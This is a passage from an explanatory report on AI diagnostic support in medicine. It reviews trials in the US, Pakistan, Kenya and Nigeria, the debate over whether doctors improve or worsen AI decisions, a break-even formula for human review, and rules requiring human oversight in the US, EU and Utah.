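| Clinician first, then model and synthesis | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Model first, synthesis optional | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15.0) |
| Model alone | 87% | – |

The study had no separate group for the synthesis, so nobody knows how much it contributed. The system also failed to show the synthesis in 10% of the clinician-first cases.

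Scores didn't differ significantly between the two orders. The model-first group scored 3.0 points higher, but the 95% interval runs from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the model's score: 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract and a median of 89.5% in the discussion.

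The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (interval 1.1 to 16). This is the best evidence for letting the model go first, but it was one of several secondary results and came from only six cases. The trial also assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to one order or the other, which makes chance differences between the groups more likely.

Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* correctly reports that overall performance didn't differ significantly between the two orders, and gives the 8.9-point result separately. But the headline overstates the findings. The model did outscore physicians who had only conventional resources, but its lead over physicians who used it was not significant, and six cases can't support a claim about "many diseases".

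The model-first result doesn't show that physicians used the advice wisely, either, because the model scored higher than unaided physicians and simply copying it would have raised their scores. In the skin study, physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view became more likely to defer to it. Extra deference improves or worsens results depending on whether the model is usually right.

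Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. In this invented example, the doctor adopts the model's answer in 80% of cases when they see it before committing to a diagnosis, and in 60% when they see it afterward. The doctor can't tell which answers are wrong, so these rates are the same whether the model is right or wrong.

| Cases in which the model is right | Doctor's correct answers, model first | Doctor's correct answers, doctor first |
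|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 68 | 56 |
| 20 of 100 | 32 | 44 |

The best order therefore depends on how the model compares with the doctor on the patients at hand. A clinic might let the model go first on problems where it has a strong local record, and ask doctors to commit to a judgment first where it has a weak record or none. The trials don't support one order for all doctors, models and diseases.

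### When the second opinion repeats the first

Asking the doctor to answer first keeps the doctor's judgement independent, but the doctor's answers can then influence the model. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but its input already contained them. The researchers later checked a sample of 58 encounters, 29 from each group, to see whether the model's supposedly independent analysis had shifted towards the doctor's view.

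To allow for chance agreement, the researchers compared the physicians' answers with two sets of model analyses of the same cases, one written after the model saw those answers and one written for the other group without seeing them.

| Complete overlap with the physician's answers | Model had not seen them | Model had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| All three diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| All recommended next steps | 24% | 52% |

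The sample covered only two of the six cases, and GPT-4o judged which items matched, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the increase is large and consistent with the content steering that Lopez and colleagues later measured in other models.

This drift makes the synthesis less trustworthy because the table may list a diagnosis as coming from both the physician and the model when the model only copied it from the physician.

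Software could prevent this by sending the model only the case and hiding its analysis until the doctor has submitted a diagnosis, then comparing the two. Neither group in the trial worked this way, because either the doctor saw the model's view first or the model was given the doctor's. A trial of this method would show whether it helps doctors catch more errors or only takes longer.

A doctor who sees both views still has to choose between them. When clinicians went first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total). Yet nearly all participants said the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential diagnosis.

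Some physicians caught mistakes. One noticed that the model had listed a fever for a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and the model corrected itself. That error was easy to check against the case, but a missing diagnosis is harder to notice. This is a reason for a display to link each claim to the finding behind it and to list any diagnoses in the doctor's differential that the model has left out.

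### Errors in working clinics

Doctors had unusually good conditions for catching errors in the written cases. The Lahore physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, with the history and test results already in front of them. In a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, the median visit lasted 11 minutes, including talking to the patient. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe how GPT-4o reviewed the notes of clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

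The clinical officer made a plan first, and the system then showed a green, yellow or red light. A red light meant that the model had flagged a critical problem in the plan. In the Lahore display, red meant that the model's advice was doubtful. A clinic that used both systems would need to make this difference very clear.

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red alerts. They judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Bad advice was much rarer than in the Lahore trials, where half the recommendations contained errors.

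Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the 82 cases where it was neutral or unsafe, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of all 1,000 decisions unjustified. Even if these included all 82 decisions made with neutral or unsafe advice, the other 634 involved advice that the panel had rated safe. Clinicians probably underused good advice more often than they followed bad advice, so a warning that made them generally more suspicious could have done more harm than good.

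The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the model gave a green light to a bad plan. The model also read the clinician's notes before responding, the arrangement that led to drift in the US trial. The reviewers hadn't examined the patients, so they could have missed advice that was wrong because the notes were incomplete.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at two clinics in Nigeria. In early 2025, 21 community health workers drafted a care plan for each of 660 patient visits and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician then examined and treated the same patient without using the model. The researchers could therefore check whether each suggestion moved the health worker's plan towards the physician's or away from it.

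The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those that affected tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of all the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's, even though they had drafted their own plans first and had been told in training that the feedback might be flawed.

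These health workers had much less training than doctors, and the physician's plan was not always right. But the study shows why reviewers who see only the notes may miss a model's errors. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the AI-assisted versions, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement.

Doctors in another live trial showed no sign of copying a model wholesale. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers did little better than chance at telling those specialists' notes from the notes of doctors whose patients hadn't used it. However, the comparison didn't test whether doctors noticed the chatbot's mistakes, and a few bad decisions would hardly change the overall pattern.

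Rare errors also take a lot of checking time to find. If a clinician spent one extra minute on each of 1,000 alerts like those in Kenya and caught every unsafe recommendation, finding each one would take about 24 minutes. The extra checking may be worthwhile when the advice is to stop a vital medicine, but an 11-minute visit doesn't leave room for it every time. A clinic could reserve the extra minute for recommendations that could cause serious harm, or for cases where the doctor's and the model's independent answers differed.

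## Does a doctor's final say improve decisions, and where is it required?

Most clinical AI systems let a doctor overrule the model. This protects patients from the model's mistakes, but it also allows a doctor to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay arguing that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use AI.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote the essay with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. The Khoslas have a commercial interest in its conclusion. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health and that Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describes Curai's business as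 autonomous care.

### The argument for AI alone

The essay's argument has three steps:

1. Language models rival or outperform doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. Doctors who check the AI's work on these tasks will therefore tend to make it worse.

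Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons why doctors would be poor supervisors of AI. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They report that about 75% of studies found this tendency and that it is strongest among experts. The other is deskilling, in which doctors who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to check it. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

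The evidence for the first step comes mostly from written cases and simulated patients. In one study, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. In another, a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed difficult cases about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet they would normally use for a hard case.

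For the second step, the essay cites *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which reports a trial from late 2023. Fifty doctors worked through up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

These results don't show that doctors overruled good advice. The researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own prompts, so many may never have seen an answer that would score 92%. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the model's analysis first did not score significantly lower than the model alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found no significant difference between AI-assisted doctors and AI alone, but its estimate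 was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction.

### What 106 experiments found

The broadest support for the second step is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed.

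To compare experiments with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. A *g* of 0.5 means one group scored half a standard deviation higher.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

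Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. They had comparable participants, AI accuracy and screens, and differed only in subject matter.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can recognise a bad suggestion, but someone who can barely tell real reviews from fake ones has little basis for overruling the AI. The explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it.

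The results don't establish that a doctor will always worsen the decisions of an AI that is better on average. Most of the experiments tested earlier kinds of AI, and about 85% of the measurements came from tasks with a fixed set of options. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because when people and AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the combination is compared with that higher score.

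Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse studies. They had included 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 54 experiments had measured AI alone.

The new analysis weakens the part of the earlier finding that favoured people, because people who were stronger than the AI no longer did much better working with it than working alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a doctor may contribute more by doing the parts of a case the AI does badly than by approving everything it produces.

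*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for human-AI teams. This doesn't necessarily contradict the meta-analyses, because a team can improve on doctors alone and still do worse than AI alone.

### When a reviewer does more good than harm

A reviewer improves an AI's accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 900 right. A doctor reviews every case, corrects 40% of the wrong diagnoses and mistakenly changes 5% of the right ones. The doctor corrects 40 errors but introduces 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

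This doctor is eight times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to change a right one to a wrong one. But the AI makes nine times as many right diagnoses as wrong ones, so the doctor has more opportunities to introduce errors than to fix them. The table applies the same rates to AIs of different accuracy.

| AI alone | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses spoiled | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
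| 70.0% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 80.0% | 80 | 40 | 84.0% |
| 90.0% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 96.0% | 16 | 48 | 92.8% |

If $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects and $b$ the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils, accuracy after review is

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

Review improves accuracy when the gain, $(1-a)f$, is greater than the loss, $ab$. Rearranging gives

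$$a < \frac{f}{f+b}$$

For this doctor, the break-even point is an AI accuracy of 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%. As the AI improves, the reviewer must become more accurate or more reluctant to intervene. g-AMIE's diagnostic accuracy was above the break-even point for the doctors who edited its notes, since they worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. With the 96% accurate AI, the doctor introduces three errors for each one they correct. Review would still be worthwhile if the errors the doctor corrects are, on average, more than three times as harmful as the ones they introduce. That could happen if the doctor mainly catches missed heart attacks and introduces errors in diagnosing mild rashes.

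Reviewing fewer cases can also help. Suppose software flags 100 of the 1,000 cases as doubtful, and these contain 20 of the AI's 40 mistakes. At the same rates, the doctor corrects eight diagnoses and spoils four. Accuracy rises from 96% to 96.4%, instead of falling to 92.8% as it does when the doctor reviews every case, and the doctor has 900 fewer cases to read. The doubtful cases are hard to find, though, because an AI can assign high confidence to a wrong diagnosis.

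### What a case description leaves out

A written case already contains most of what a doctor needs to know, but a patient may not realise which details matter. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often do better than doctors once someone has assembled the facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He disagrees with the essay he is responding to about how much of medicine this applies to.

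Wachter cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the problem than when it received the written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing someone else's illness. In their example, a participant read that the patient had the worst headache of their life and told the AI only that it was a bad headache. A real patient would be less likely to leave that out. The objection is reasonable, but real patients can leave out other things, such as a medicine they don't think is relevant.

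Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a study of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and a doctor with access to its recommendations then saw the patient. Reviewers preferred the AI's recommendations to the doctors'. Real visits are better evidence than written cases, but doctors with access to an AI's output don't always read it, as the Boston trial showed.

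The study may also be weak evidence about harder cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a critique of what appears to be the same study, points out that the patients used virtual urgent care for simple complaints, mainly respiratory or urinary. The AI still wasn't confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. A doctor would have to treat those patients, so the result supports dividing the work between doctors and AI more than removing the doctor.

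Average accuracy can also hide rare but serious mistakes. An AI that is right more often than a doctor could still do more harm if its few errors include sending home patients with meningitis. A trial with several hundred patients could easily miss such errors, whether the AI makes them or doctors introduce them, so both supporters and critics of human review need evidence about severe harm.

Besides choosing a diagnosis and a treatment, doctors find out what risks a patient will accept, explain the alternatives and obtain consent. They may know that a patient can't afford a drug or has nobody at home to help after an operation. The American Medical Association (AMA) takes this position. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test isn't the same as practising medicine.

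This is a good argument for keeping doctors involved, but it doesn't show that they should be able to change every diagnosis. A clinic could have a doctor discuss the options with the patient while limiting when the doctor may depart from the AI's diagnosis. Accountability is harder to separate from control, because it would be unfair to hold doctors responsible for decisions they had no power to change.

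### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

Some of the best evidence from ordinary care comes from Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network where Agweyu and colleagues ran their trial. With its tool, AI Consult, the clinician makes the decisions and the AI checks for mistakes, which is the reverse of the arrangement in the *JAMA* essay.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda built its decision support tool. An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians asked, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The new version sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines. Clinicians can choose whether to read a yellow alert, but they must acknowledge a red one before continuing. They can then change the plan or keep it.

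The timing and number of alerts both mattered. Penda first tried checking the notes when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In early tests, missing details of a patient's history triggered red alerts so often that Penda relaxed the rule.

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half its clinicians at 15 clinics and compared 39,849 visits. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

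Access to the tool alone made little difference in the first month. Clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the tool would have shown to clinicians without it, and the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small and not statistically significant. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and told clinicians how their response to alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with the tool that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while the equivalent figure without the tool stayed at about 40%.

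The doctors also found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where the last check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46.2% where it was red. A clinician who checked only the red cases would have missed many mistakes.

OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the doctors who rated the visits. These doctors agreed only modestly with one another about what counted as an error. They saw only notes, so some of the improvement could reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

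In the randomised trial that followed, from April to July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues tested whether AI Consult benefited patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, including unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't.

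After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That description could mislead readers, because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

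The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. No serious harm was linked to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The experts who reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician, uses this contrast to criticise the *JAMA* essay. He argues that most of the essay's evidence concerns steps in care, such as choosing a test, and that doing these steps better doesn't always make patients healthier. The same criticism applies to much of the evidence for human review.

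A clinician can add to a model's advice by examining the patient, as one visit at Penda shows. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer there, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. She received a yellow alert from the model about his high heart rate, which she had overlooked, with an instruction to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

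Neither Penda study tests whether AI alone would do better than a clinician with AI, because neither had a group of patients treated by AI alone. Researchers could start with a narrow, low-risk task and randomly assign patients to have an AI decide alone or with a doctor who can change its decision. In a 2023 trial that the *JAMA* essay cites, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. That suggests some tasks are ready for such a test, although the trial did not compare the AI with the same AI under a doctor's review.

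### Where the rules require a person

The rules differ by country and by what the software does, and they seldom require a doctor to approve every output. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, according to Agweyu and colleagues, so clinicians had the final decision because Penda designed the tool that way.

US federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or gives recommendations directly to patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026.

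This gives companies a reason to leave the decision to a doctor, but it doesn't ban autonomous AI. A company can ask the FDA to authorise its product as a medical device instead. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. The article does not require a doctor to sign off on each decision. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply these requirements to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed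 postponing that date to as late as August 2028.

Utah has gone further towards letting AI act alone. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the AI could then renew others in that class without a doctor's prior approval.

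A fixed number of reviews is a clear rule, but 250 is too few to rule out uncommon errors. Even if doctors found no mistakes in the first 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by the same calculation as for the Boston chats. That might be acceptable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner, because a wrong renewal could cause serious bleeding. The number of reviews could depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

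Regulators are still working out how to judge systems that act more like clinicians. Axios reports that in August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI medical devices much as doctors are assessed. It is still largely unsettled who would be liable for an autonomous system's mistakes and how insurers would pay for its work.
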